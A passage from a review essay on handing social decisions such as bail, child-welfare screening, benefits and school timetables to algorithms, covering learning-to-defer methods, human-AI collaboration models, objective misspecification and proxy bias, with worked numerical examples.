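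Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate leaves open whether the other judges predicted well. In simulations, letting a model make only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes improved on judges alone. Letting it make every decision had an ambiguous result that depended on the preferences assumed about jailing and misconduct. The evidence for replacing judges is therefore strongest for the decisions in which they make systematic mistakes.

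Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges who could override a bail algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even without predicting badly. If the judge's released defendants misbehave more often in that comparison, the judge has picked the wrong people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the rest did better.

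To learn what the better judges did differently, the researchers collected facts the algorithm hadn't used from case reports. The successful judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult, while the unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Defenders of human judgment are therefore right that useful extra information existed, but most of these judges used it poorly. This explanation is tentative because there were so few judges. Still, abolishing overrides would also remove the good ones, and to keep those, a court would need records of how each judge's overrides had turned out.

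### From a simulation to a courtroom

No court has let Kleinberg and colleagues' model decide bail, and a simulation leaves out how other people in the system would respond. If a program decided every release, prosecutors might change the charges they brought, and defence lawyers would learn which facts affected its decisions. The patterns in the training data would then become less reliable.

The tools that courts use are also much simpler than the model in the study. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression and rounded them so that staff could score cases easily. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one body using advanced machine learning to assess offenders in practice, Pennsylvania's parole board. They add that machine learning hasn't consistently beaten older methods at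 predicting crime, perhaps because the usual inputs are few and simple.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. They used a trial in which showing judges the recommendations made no detectable difference to their error rates. The judges chose between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large one. The tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did and produced more false alarms, so following them would have imposed cash bonds on more people who didn't need them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to automate bail decisions today, because the simulated performance of a better tool doesn't justify automating with the one an agency already has.

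### Forecasting events and forecasting lives

Wang and colleagues object that social outcomes are hard to predict. AI systems have since become far better forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares bots with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a platform where people and programs estimate the chances of future events. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of bots by about 20 points per question. The professionals' lead fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

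The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI models with a group of forecasters who have exceptional records. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. The claim that software can't forecast social events as well as a skilled person is out of date.

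A tie with professionals measures relative skill, and both sides can tie on a question that neither can answer well, so it doesn't show that one person's life is predictable. The events on these platforms also leave a long public record. For a typical question, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, forecasters can consult past deliveries, factory news and analysts' estimates. But a defendant may miss court because the person driving them cancelled that morning, and nothing in the file will mention it. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that six bail tools ranked a person who went on to misbehave as riskier than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time. A language model that read the whole file might do better, but only to the extent that the file records the causes of the person's behaviour.

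Forecasting platforms also do not have the problem of missing outcomes. Tesla publishes its deliveries regardless of what anyone predicted, whereas a court that jails a defendant never learns whether its prediction was right.

Decisions also require answers to conditional questions. A hotline team wants to know what will happen to a child if an investigator visits and if nobody does. Alexander lists conditional forecasting as an open challenge, and asks how much the bots' success declines as questions become less traditional. If their success extends to conditional questions, the case for letting a system choose the action will be considerably stronger than the one the bail studies support.

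### A goal that the public can read

Besides accuracy, supporters argue that a program's trade-offs can be examined. Every bail decision trades the risk of releasing someone who will offend against that of jailing someone who wouldn't have. When judges decide, each makes that trade privately, and a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge is sitting. A program needs an explicit threshold. Legislators can argue about whether it should be 20% or 40%, and an auditor can rerun the program on thousands of old cases to see who would have gone to jail under each, which is impossible with a judge. These advantages depend on publication, though. Northpointe had COMPAS's rules in writing but didn't publish them, so Eric Loomis got no benefit from their being written down.

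Discretion can also defeat a goal that the public has already chosen. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, analyse an employment service whose program recommends help, such as a training course, for each job seeker. Policymakers choose the program, perhaps after a public poll, and local officials review its recommendations. The policymakers want the program *A* that maximises

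*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + *w*₁*ρ*₁(*A*) + … + *w*ₗ*ρ*ₗ(*A*)

Here *g* is the main objective, for example a fall in unemployment. Each *ρ* is a statistic that matters for social reasons, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each weight *w* is how much that statistic matters. If officials can change any recommendation, policymakers have no control over the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that capping the share of recommendations officials may change doesn't fully solve this, because policymakers who ignore the likely changes can still choose the wrong program.

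Officials can do a lot of damage by changing a few of the system's recommendations. Suppose there are 100 job seekers and 20 course places, and the system gives ten of the places to parents returning to work, the group the policy is meant to favour. An official who thinks parents drop out moves five of those places to other people. This changes only ten of the 100 recommendations, since five people lose a place and five gain one, but it halves the number of places for parents.

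Something like this may have happened in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending, which is broadly what the legislature had asked for. But judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence declined over time. These departures tended to bring longer sentences for Black defendants, which the legislature had not asked for.

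Tschiatschek and colleagues want officials to have a clearly defined role rather than be removed, and they want better explanations of what the policy is trying to achieve. They also take the policymakers' goals as given. If the weights are unjust or leave out something important, an official who departs from the program may be the only person protecting the job seeker. The argument for removing discretion is easier to accept where few people dispute the aim, as with renewing a routine prescription, than where the aim is what people mainly disagree about.

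*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, disputes the view that a person is owed a human decision whatever the public has chosen. Huq finds that none of four possible grounds justifies such a right in general: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harms to third parties. Huq argues that people should instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which they could enforce in court and which would incorporate due process, privacy and equality.

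Research on judges gives some support to Huq's doubts about reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with two factors best described three quarters of the participants' bail decisions. The reasons such a judge gives a defendant may not describe how the judge decided. But the judge can still consider a new fact and change the decision, which a program can do only if its designers have provided for it.

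Huq's right would also be hard to enforce at present. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 10% of the people it rates at 10% risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq asks for more than this, but very few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report even statistical calibration.

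## The case for dividing decisions between people and machines

The bail research suggests an arrangement that neither camp proposes, in which a model takes over only the decisions that judges tend to get wrong. Supporters of dividing decisions generalise this idea by asking whether a person or a machine should act in each case, or in each part of a case, and they expect the answer to vary. A benefits office might let software renew payments for people whose circumstances haven't changed, and send disputed refusals to an official.

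Grove and Meehl objected to using two methods together because an office with two conflicting forecasts still has to choose one. Dividing the decisions meets that objection by settling in advance which cases people decide and which the system decides. The other arguments still apply, because the system acts without a person on the cases assigned to it. Those cases fall under autonomous optimisation and need the same justification.

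### Handing over a case

Deferral is a rule by which a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied programs that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that low confidence is the wrong test, because the person who then decides the case may do worse. Their example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about the kind without pigment. If the doctor is wrong about that kind even more often, the program should decide those cases despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows some other illness very well, the program should hand over even cases of that illness in which it is fairly confident.

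The rule therefore compares two expected losses. A loss is the cost of an error, and an expected loss is its average over cases that look like this one. The system hands over case *x* if

*L*ₚ(*x*) + *c*(*x*) < *L*ₛ(*x*)

Here *L*ₚ is the person's expected loss, *L*ₛ is the system's, and *c* is the cost of the person's time. If every error counts as a loss of 1, *L*ₚ is the chance that the person's answer is wrong, and *L*ₛ is the chance that the system's best answer is wrong. A cost of 0.05 means the office would do up to 20 reviews to avoid one error.

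To estimate the two losses, a developer needs past cases that record the facts, the person's decision and the right answer. The developer trains one model to predict the right answer from the facts and uses the probability of its most likely answer to estimate *L*ₛ. A second model, trained to predict from the same facts whether the person was right, is used to estimate *L*ₚ.

This method has a weakness, according to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A model trained without regard to the person tries to fit every case, including those the person would have handled well. If the model is simple or the data are few, it would do better to concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train a single model that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case with right answer *y*, the model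 receives the penalty

−log *p*(*y*) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log *p*(defer)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer. The penalty shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right answer and, in cases the person got right, on deferring. They prove that the model with the lowest expected penalty defers exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. This is the rule above with the person's time counted as free, and they note that a cost for time is easy to add. In one test with 2,000 training images, the joint method got 70% of cases right, against 62% for the two separate models.

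In these experiments, software usually stood in for the human decision-maker. Madras and colleagues used data on COMPAS defendants and simulated a judge with a model that had one extra fact, whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently. This gave the simulated judge part of the answer, and its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the system. They then made the judge less accurate overall than the system by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The deferring system then passed mainly older defendants to the judge, and the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

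Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person more realistically in an image-sorting test by drawing the person's answers from labels that crowdworkers had given. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. The system sorted about half the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. Combined accuracy was 96.3%, a small gain over the person alone, but the person had only about half the images to sort.

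Dividing decisions can also make errors less equal between groups. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged as offensive than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the system and 0.03 for the simulated person. When they used two separate models to divide the tweets between the system and the person, the gap rose to 0.45, about twice the system's gap. An office therefore has to check the errors of the whole arrangement, since checking each party separately would not have revealed this increase.

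### A worked example

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, of which 700 are routine and 300 are unusual. The system is right in 95% of the routine cases and 65% of the unusual ones. The person is right in 88% of the routine cases and 80% of the unusual ones.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 665 | 195 | 860 |
| Person alone | 616 | 240 | 856 |
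| Perfect deferral | 665 | 240 | 905 |
| Perfect deferral, but the person is right in only 70% of unusual cases | 665 | 210 | 875 |

The system and the person are almost equally accurate overall, but the system does better on routine cases and the person does better on unusual ones. Perfect deferral, in which every unusual case goes to the person and every routine one stays with the system, gets 45 more cases right than the system alone. This requires the person to review 300 cases, or about seven for each error avoided.

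If the person gets only 70% of the unusual cases right, the gain falls to 15, and each error avoided takes 20 reviews. By the formula, deferral is worthwhile at 80% if a review costs less than 0.15 times as much as an error, and at 70% only if it costs less than 0.05 times as much. At 60%, deferral would get 845 cases right, fewer than the system alone, even though the system would still defer the cases it gets wrong most often. The argument for deferral therefore requires evidence that the person does better than the system on those cases, not only that the system does badly on them.

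### When the person and the system know the same things

With deferral, either the system or a person decides each case, and the person doesn't see the system's answer. An office could instead show the system's estimate to the person who decides, as in the Colorado trial. Which arrangement works better depends partly on how much the person's information overlaps with the system's.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that most flags are mistakes. Two flags based on separate evidence raise the chance to 83%. If the program has only reread the doctor's X-ray and reached the same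 conclusion, its flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes that flag for independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%.

This mistake is called correlation neglect, and it amounts to counting shared evidence twice. To work out when it matters, Amin and colleagues imagine that the world contains many small clues about some quantity, such as how ill a patient is. The person has seen some of the clues and the AI has seen some. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had. An estimate's precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, grows with the number of clues behind it. Let *q* be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, *h* that of the person's clues and *a* that of the AI's. The average squared errors are then

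- person alone: 1 / (*q* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*q* + *a*)
- person who sees the AI's estimate and double counts: 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *q* + *h* + *a*

In the last line, 1/*T* is the error the person would make if all the AI's clues were new. The rest is the error added by overlap, because repeated clues bring no new information and the person also gives them too much weight.

If *q*, *h* and *a* are all 1, the person and the AI are equally good and each has an error of 0.5 alone. If a fifth of the AI's clues are repeats, the advised person's error falls to 0.38. If nine tenths are repeats, it rises to 0.53, which is worse than either of them alone. Advice stops helping when three quarters are repeats. The harm comes from counting the repeats twice, because someone who discounted them correctly would still benefit slightly from advice at nine tenths, with an error of 0.49.

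In the model, when overlap is high and the person and the AI have fairly similar abilities, the advised person does worse than either would alone. Advice from a much weaker AI also makes the person worse than they would be alone, though still better than the AI. A much stronger AI improves the person's decisions, but it would do better still by itself. Above an overlap of 0.75 with these numbers, synergy is impossible because the advised person never beats the better of the two working alone. If less than half of the AI's clues are repeats, advice helps even when the AI is weak.

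This suggests combining a person and the AI where their knowledge differs and choosing one of them where it doesn't. The model also implies that as the AI improves, using it alone eventually becomes the best choice, however much their knowledge overlaps, but only if people keep double counting evidence. If a person weighs the evidence correctly, using the AI alone is never the best choice.

A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, since it may simply extract more information from the same records. Giving software access to what staff know could increase it. For example, the notes of a hotline call would give an agent an allegation that the team has already heard. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new from repeated information.

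They haven't tested the model on data, and Colorado's experience doesn't fit it well. The overlap there was probably high, since the teams had access to nearly all the same records, yet the scores seem to have helped. Perhaps the teams hadn't taken in all the facts behind each score, or perhaps they discounted the score because it repeated history they already knew.

### Dividing the work within a case

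An office can also split a single case between people and software. The hotline already does this when software gathers the records and staff choose the response. A designer then has to decide whether the person or the software goes first.

*Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) simulates a human and an AI that each make a series of choices with good or bad outcomes. Each choice follows an average of earlier ones. The simulated human gives recent choices more weight, while the AI weights all earlier choices equally and makes more of them. When the two worked in parallel, results were best when the AI made about five times as many choices as the human and the human's task was simple. When they worked in sequence, results were best when a strong human went first and the AI continued from there. Organisations more often use the reverse order,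 with an AI generating options and a person choosing among them.

This happens because the AI's averaging carries a good start forward. It also carries a bad start forward, and after a weak human, an AI that chose at random did better than one that followed the rule. Nothing in the simulation corresponds to a family or a defendant, so it can't show who should go first at a hotline. But the same thing could easily happen there when a team edits a note that an agent has drafted, since the draft's mistakes may remain after the editing.

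People dividing the work may also want to keep some tasks from the machine, however well it performs. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for software engineering and manufacturing. Its program can assign a task to a person, to the AI or to one of three combinations of the two, including "supervised" work, in which the AI leads and a person validates the result. Rules first remove the forbidden options. A learning algorithm then chooses among the rest, increasingly favouring those that have worked well on similar tasks.

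One study compared rules for dividing tasks between people and AI at five levels of strictness. Light and moderate rules stop the AI from acting alone when a task is too risky, the workers are too inexperienced or the processes aren't mature enough. Strong rules also require supervision for listed tasks, such as code review and quality inspection. Very strong rules reserve certain tasks for people, such as analysing a client's requirements or supervising safety.

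| Rules | Software: tasks the AI does alone | Software: cost per feature | Manufacturing: tasks the AI does alone | Manufacturing: cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | €161 | 40.1% | €147 |
| Light | 55.0% | €162 | 38.7% | €145 |
| Moderate | 22.7% | €185 | 14.7% | €151 |
| Strong | 0% | €199 | 3.1% | €139 |
| Very strong | 0% | €244 | 3.1% | €145 |

Most of the work that the rules took from the AI became supervised work. In software, the share of supervised tasks rose from 17% with no rules to 88% with strong rules. This raised costs in software but slightly lowered them in manufacturing, partly because it tired the simulated workers less. Having no rules was cheapest in four of eight scenarios, and strong rules were cheapest in the other four. When Pelechano and colleagues doubled the length of the simulation, moderate rules became cheaper than none in both standard scenarios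 because the algorithm had more time to learn what worked within the limits.

Letting the AI do everything was cheaper than any of these arrangements in all eight scenarios, and cost €39 per feature in the standard software scenario. That result depends heavily on the assumption that an hour of human work costs €50 and an hour of AI work costs €2. The rates at which people tire, lose trust and lose skill are also assumed, and none of the tasks is a decision about a person. Even so, the simulation shows that the rules need an argument other than cost or quality if the machine is cheaper and produces better work, as it did here. An office that keeps people involved must then have another reason, such as keeping decisions accountable or having someone able to step in when the machine fails.

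### Where division fails

Deferral works only if the system recognises the cases it should hand over. In the worked example, if it identifies 200 of the 300 unusual cases and treats the other 100 as routine, the total falls from 905 to 890. If it identifies none, the total falls back to 860. The danger is that the system will be confident when it is wrong. The hospital model that rated patients with asthma as low risk might not have handed those patients over, because nothing in its data suggested a problem.

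Experiments with images show how this happens when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of models on increasingly distorted Earth-observation images. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell to zero as the distortion grew, and for the most overconfident models, setting predictions aside reduced accuracy. Training a system to defer doesn't solve the problem. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that such systems struggled with blurred and noisy images, and that one sometimes deferred fewer cases when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring. Case records aren't images, but they change too, as Allegheny found when its public-benefit data no longer resembled the data from its training years. A fixed rule, such as sending every allegation of a certain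 type to the team, doesn't depend on the system's confidence, but it protects only against the kinds of case that somebody anticipated.

The formula also requires an error rate for the person, and few offices have enough data to estimate one. Suppose an official was right in 24 of 30 unusual cases whose outcomes are known. That is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. At the bottom of that range, the official is worse than the system in the example. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes. But the bail judges who could override an algorithm differed in how well they did so, and a rule based on the average judge would give too few cases to those who did it well and too many to the rest.

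Running the system doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that the losses of experts whom a system didn't consult are generally unavailable. An official who sees only the handed-over cases leaves no record of how they would have decided the others. People also get better or worse over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses this by basing each handover on the expert's recent results, and its method adapted better than earlier ones in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. But an official's recent results are an even smaller sample than the 30 cases above, and it may take years to learn whether a decision about a child was right.

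Another worry is that officials who get only the hard cases may tire faster, lose their sense of what a normal case looks like and gradually lose skill. The 80% in the worked example describes someone who also sees 700 routine cases. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a fixed function that the system has to adapt to, so their experiments can't detect such a change. Pelechano and colleagues do let their simulated workers tire. Moving from strong to very strong rules, which reserved the most critical tasks for people, raised fatigue from 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale that ends at 1. That result follows from their assumptions about fatigue and isn't evidence about real staff.

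Hard cases can also arrive faster than people can deal with them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of deferring, *c*, depend on how busy the reviewers are. When no cases are waiting, *c* is small. When 40 families are waiting, *c* is larger because each new case delays the rest, so under the formula the system will keep cases that it would have handed over on a quieter day. A family's chance of a human decision would then depend partly on the length of the queue.

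Both losses depend on there being a right answer, and this is the most serious difficulty for decisions about people. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that in fields such as urban planning and healthcare allocation, people disagree even about what the problem is. If a hotline judged its decisions by whether the child was later removed into foster care, a team that investigated would tend to look right, because investigating makes removal more likely.

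Even with perfect records, someone would have to weigh needless investigations against missed injuries. The worked example avoided this by counting every error equally. If the system makes more errors of one kind and the staff more of the other, changing the weights can change which of them should decide a case, so the division of labour depends on the same disputed goals that make the decision hard. An office can still divide such decisions by a rule that doesn't rely on estimated accuracy, such as Colorado's mandatory investigation of clear sexual-abuse allegations.

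## Can the goal of a social decision be written down?

An agency can write down an objective for a social policy problem by listing what it can measure and leaving out the rest, even if Rittel and Webber are right that such problems have no agreed objective. How much harm this does depends on whether the omitted things compete with the measured ones, and on how hard the system optimises.

### The service that nobody measured

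A hypothetical agency splits 100 hours of staff time a week between home visits, job advice and a phone line for lonely people. Each service is worth the square root of its hours, because the first hours do more good than later ones. An even split is worth 3 × √33.3, or 17.3. But the agency measures only visits and job advice, and it uses a program to maximise their combined value.

| Hours for visits, advice and phone line | Measured score | True worth |
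|---|---|---|
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| 49.5, 49.5, 1 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Mild optimisation does little damage here. Taking the first 13 hours from the phone line does about 0.2 units of damage. But a program that maximises the measured score will also take the last hour, which does 0.9 units of damage and raises the score by less than 0.1.

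If logarithms replace the square roots, there is no limit to the loss. This would suit a service that people can't go entirely without, such as insulin deliveries. An even split is then worth 10.5. The total is 7.8 when the third service gets one hour and 3.2 when it gets 36 seconds, and it keeps falling as the time approaches zero. The measured score stays at about 7.8 as the third service's time falls from one hour towards zero.

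Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The person always wants more of every feature, but the features compete for limited resources. If the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it to get more of a feature in the objective.

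The lowest value may be tolerable. If a service's worth is the square root of its hours, for example, a service with no hours is worth zero and can't be worth less. A second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited loss. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of worth *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact.) Second, the omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, the loss is unlimited whichever features the objective mentions and whatever method the machine uses. Diminishing returns, which are common in public services, help to produce the first condition.

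The theorem describes where optimisation ends if nothing stops it. A law that guaranteed the phone line 20 hours would limit the damage in the example. If home visits also relieved loneliness, maximising them might help the callers. In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer complained that the assumptions about always wanting more "are doing a lot of work". Another objected that engineers build systems for specific tasks and test the objective as they go.

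A milder version may have occurred in Louisville, Kentucky, where the school district began the 2023 school year with bus routes from the company AlphaRoute. According to Fortune (2023), the superintendent said the old schedule had "some room for error" and the new one had none. Spare time in a schedule costs money, so a program that economises on buses will remove that time unless the objective gives it a value. The district also erred by adding thousands of stops after receiving the routes without allowing drivers enough extra time for them.

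Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the program to change anything the objective omits, so the phone line would keep its hours. The other is to keep revising the objective. Suppose the agency starts with 64 hours of visits, 32 of job advice and 4 of phone calls. An extra hour would do the most good on the phone line and the second most in job advice, so the agency measures only those two services and lets the program take hours from visits. The agency often checks which two services most need another hour and measures those instead. If the program moves hours slowly compared with the checks and wastes none, each step is an improvement until the hours are split evenly.

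One of the reviewers pointed out that the second remedy requires knowledge the agency lacks. To know where another hour would do the most good, the agency must know the true worth of each service, and if it knew that, it could use that worth as the objective. The first remedy also fails when the world changes on its own. If the objective omits the height of a growing tree, the machine has to keep cutting the tree back to hold its height constant.

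### Health costs and health needs

An objective can include the right thing but measure it wrongly for some people. Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complicated needs, and choose them using a score that predicts how much each patient's care will cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared such scores with patients' illnesses at a large academic hospital. At the score threshold for automatically identifying patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

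The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get care. Predicted spending was therefore a poor guide to need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

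In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) see the choice of cost as a natural result of how hospitals produce data, since many hospital records exist to support insurance billing. More careful developers might well have started from the same records. Still, Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer found a better objective by combining predictions of cost and health. It reduced the excess chronic illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%.

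This case doesn't clearly favour having a person decide. The pattern shows up only across many patients, so a doctor who saw one score at a time would have had little chance of noticing it. Researchers found it because they had a second measure of health to compare with the first, and a hotline has no second measure of that quality.

### People who know the formula

A proxy can be accurate when an agency adopts it and become less accurate because the agency uses it. In the 1990s, Colombia gave households a poverty score based on an interview, and those below a cut-off qualified for social programs. Camacho and Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that once local officials had the formula, a sharp break appeared in the scores exactly at the cut-off, with many more households just below it than just above. The break was larger in places with more competitive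 mayoral elections, which suggests that officials were altering scores to win votes.

A firm cut-off makes this cheating worthwhile because a change of one point can decide whether a household gets benefits. Officials would gain less by altering a score if a caseworker treated households just above and just below the line much the same. Secrecy would also make cheating harder, but it would prevent the family from checking the result.

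### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Even a perfect prediction can be the wrong information for a decision. Liu and colleagues contrast a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. A forecast is enough for the first decision, because an umbrella is useful if it rains and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. The doctor needs to know how the patient would do with and without the drug.

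Consider two families who have just lost their homes when an agency has one place in a support program. The first has an 80% chance of becoming homeless again without the program and a 75% chance with it. The second family's chance falls from 50% to 20%. If *Y*₀ is 1 when a family would become homeless again without help, *Y*₁ is the same with help, and *x* is what the agency knows about the family, the two ways of choosing are

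- by risk: help the family with the highest E[*Y*₀ | *x*]
- by benefit: help the family with the highest E[*Y*₀ − *Y*₁ | *x*]

The first rule picks the first family and reduces expected homelessness by 0.05 cases. The second rule picks the second family and reduces it by 0.30.

American unemployment offices have scored claimants on how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Black and colleagues of one state's system, which had 20 score levels. Its model predicted better than those in other states, but the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

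In Cook County, Illinois, guidance for judges once recommended supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for defendants above a certain level of risk. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented slightly more missed court dates among riskier defendants, but that its effect differed considerably by race and was larger on average for white defendants. They don't recommend a new policy based on these estimates. The bail simulations largely avoided the problem of estimating whether an intervention works, because a defendant in jail can't choose to miss a court date, whereas supervision or a visit from a social worker may have no effect.

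Agencies often predict risk because benefit is harder to estimate. To estimate benefit, they need past cases in which similar people did and didn't get help, but an agency that has always helped everyone with a high score has no cases of high-scoring people who went without help. A randomised trial would provide those cases, but it has to withhold the service from some people.

There is also a moral argument for choosing the first family, because it is in greater danger. Someone who believes help should go to the worst off can accept all the numbers above and still prefer the first rule.

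Kube, Das and Fowler (2019) studied this conflict in services for homeless people in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*. They estimated how likely households in a large American city were to need help again after each type of service, then searched for the assignment with the fewest predicted returns, using the same number of places. That assignment had substantially fewer predicted returns than the actual one, but a significant share of households had a worse predicted outcome. If the objective is to minimise total returns to homelessness, those losses are acceptable whenever other households gain more, though the households that lose might disagree.

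*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) examined how caseworkers made these assignments without a formula. Simple rules could reproduce many of their decisions, and the paper treats the rest as discretion. Caseworkers mostly used discretion for less vulnerable households. When they gave such a household more intensive help than the rules implied, it benefited more than a household chosen at random would have. They seem to have put vulnerable households first in general and made exceptions where help would do unusual good, which is a sensible way to combine the two aims. However, the benefits are a model's estimates, and "discretion" here means whatever the simple rules failed to predict.

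Many cities instead used a standard questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, to rank homeless people by vulnerability. It took about an hour and included sensitive personal questions. Liu and colleagues report that evaluations suggested it missed some people's vulnerability, and that its developer announced cities should phase it out.

### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 the Boston school district tried to write down what it wanted from school start times. Most of the times dated from 1990. The district was supposed to rotate them every five years but never did. Schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin report in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019) that 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor health in teenagers. Elementary schools started later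 in richer neighbourhoods.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already designed new bus routes for the district that took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year without lengthening the average ride. Start times were harder to set because if one school moves, its buses may no longer reach the next school on time, so every change affects the cost of others. The team gave each pair of schools, at each pair of start times, a penalty for how badly their bus trips fitted together. They added penalties for the district's other aims, weighted by priority. The program then took a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this until it found no more improvements.

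The other aims came from a consultation that started in 2016. The district wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. It wanted all of this to be fair. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked one. Under its plan, the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 fell from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 fell from 33% to 15%. The plan would save an estimated $18 million at most. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy of optimising start times for these aims.

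Families objected when they saw the timetable. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would have new times. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the timetable moved some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules. Others couldn't afford care for the longer afternoons, and some high-school students would finish too late for their jobs. A petition gathered over 8,000 signatures, and parents brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a committee meeting.

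The plan would have made start times more equal across racial and ethnic groups. The Regulatory Review reports that about 54% of students in each major group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the time most parents preferred. Previously, white students had the highest share, at 39%. Among elementary pupils, however, starts before 8:00 would have become more common in every group. WGBH (2017) reported that 10% of white pupils, 27% of Latino pupils and 31% of Black pupils were starting that early. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have done so.

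None of the stated aims counted an early start for a young child as a drawback, and a limit on late finishes pushes elementary schools towards early starts. Officials admitted there was little research on how these affect young children's education. As with the hours taken from the phone line, the objective didn't protect later starts for young children, so the program gave them up to meet other aims. The aims also gave no value to keeping a family's existing routine.

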